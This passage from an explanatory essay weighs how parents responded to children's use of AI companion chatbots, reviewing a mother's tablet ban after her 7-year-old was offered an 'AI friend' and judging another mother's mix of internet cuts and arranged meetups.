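Another mother went further than the academy's advice and was pleased with the result. In the *Newsweek* essay *I gave my kids iPads with every safety setting turned on*, Redeker (2026) describes taking away her two children's tablets about two years earlier. Her daughter, then about 7, had been playing a marble game when an advertisement offered her an AI friend. The girl tapped download, which sent an approval request to Redeker's phone. The girl told her mother she could talk to it about her day "when you're not around," although Redeker was a stay-at-home parent.

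Redeker refused. She called the app "a computer pretending to be a friend" and said it had no feelings and couldn't hug her daughter. Then she put both iPads in a closet. The children had tantrums for a week and then stopped asking. They now play outside, do crafts and run around with the neighbors. They use the tablets, loaded with movies, on flights and long drives.

This is weak evidence that Repasky was right, because Redeker's daughter had never used the chatbot and so had no attachment to break or daily habit to replace. She was also five years younger than Madelyn, an age when parents still arrange most of a child's time with other children. Her mother doesn't describe her as lonely, and the neighbors' children were close by. Redeker was already tired of the tablets because of the arguments and subscription charges, and she has since founded an online platform that advises parents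 on technology.

In her story, the download control brought the request to her before the app reached the iPad, but it couldn't stop an approved game from advertising an AI friend to a 7-year-old. The protests were short, which may reassure parents who put off a ban because they dread the first week. But a 12-year-old might take longer to settle after losing a chatbot they confided in than the 7-year-old did after losing a marble game.

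Redeker also explained the ban to her daughter and told her that family and friends were there if she wanted somebody to talk to, so her account doesn't show whether restriction works on its own. If a child doubts that her friends want to listen, a parent may have to do more to make sure she has people to talk to.

### Was Repasky's response a good one?

Madelyn's mother was sensible to cut internet access and arrange meetups at the same time. Cutting internet access alone could have left Madelyn without her friends' calls as well as the chatbot. If her mother had only arranged meetups, the chatbot would still have been the easier option on other days. Adding the meetups a month after blocking the chatbot would have made it easier to tell what each change did, but a mother with a lonely child has no duty to wait for that reason.

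The evidence for each measure is modest. Losing part of their internet access made adults who had volunteered for it slightly less lonely. Contact with another person helped new university students, but in older trials, extra opportunities to meet people did little by themselves. So the meetups are more important than cutting internet access, but they probably need some help, such as letting Madelyn choose the friend or talking with her on the way home about how it went.

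Cutting off Madelyn's internet access is harder to defend for long than arranging meetups. It is simple, and harder for a determined child to get around than a block on one app, so it may be justified for a few weeks. After that, a block on chatbots would keep most of the benefit and let her friends call her again. She will need the internet for school and will meet chatbots there, so at some point she has to learn what they can and can't do for her.

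Her mother could judge the meetups by whether Madelyn wants to see the same friend again, or whether she tells someone about a bad day without being asked. A cheerful mood on the day is weaker evidence, since a trip to the movies can cheer up a child who still feels alone. If Madelyn keeps refusing invitations after several weeks without a chatbot, the chatbot probably wasn't the main reason she was declining calls, and a visit to her doctor would be a better next step than a stricter ban.
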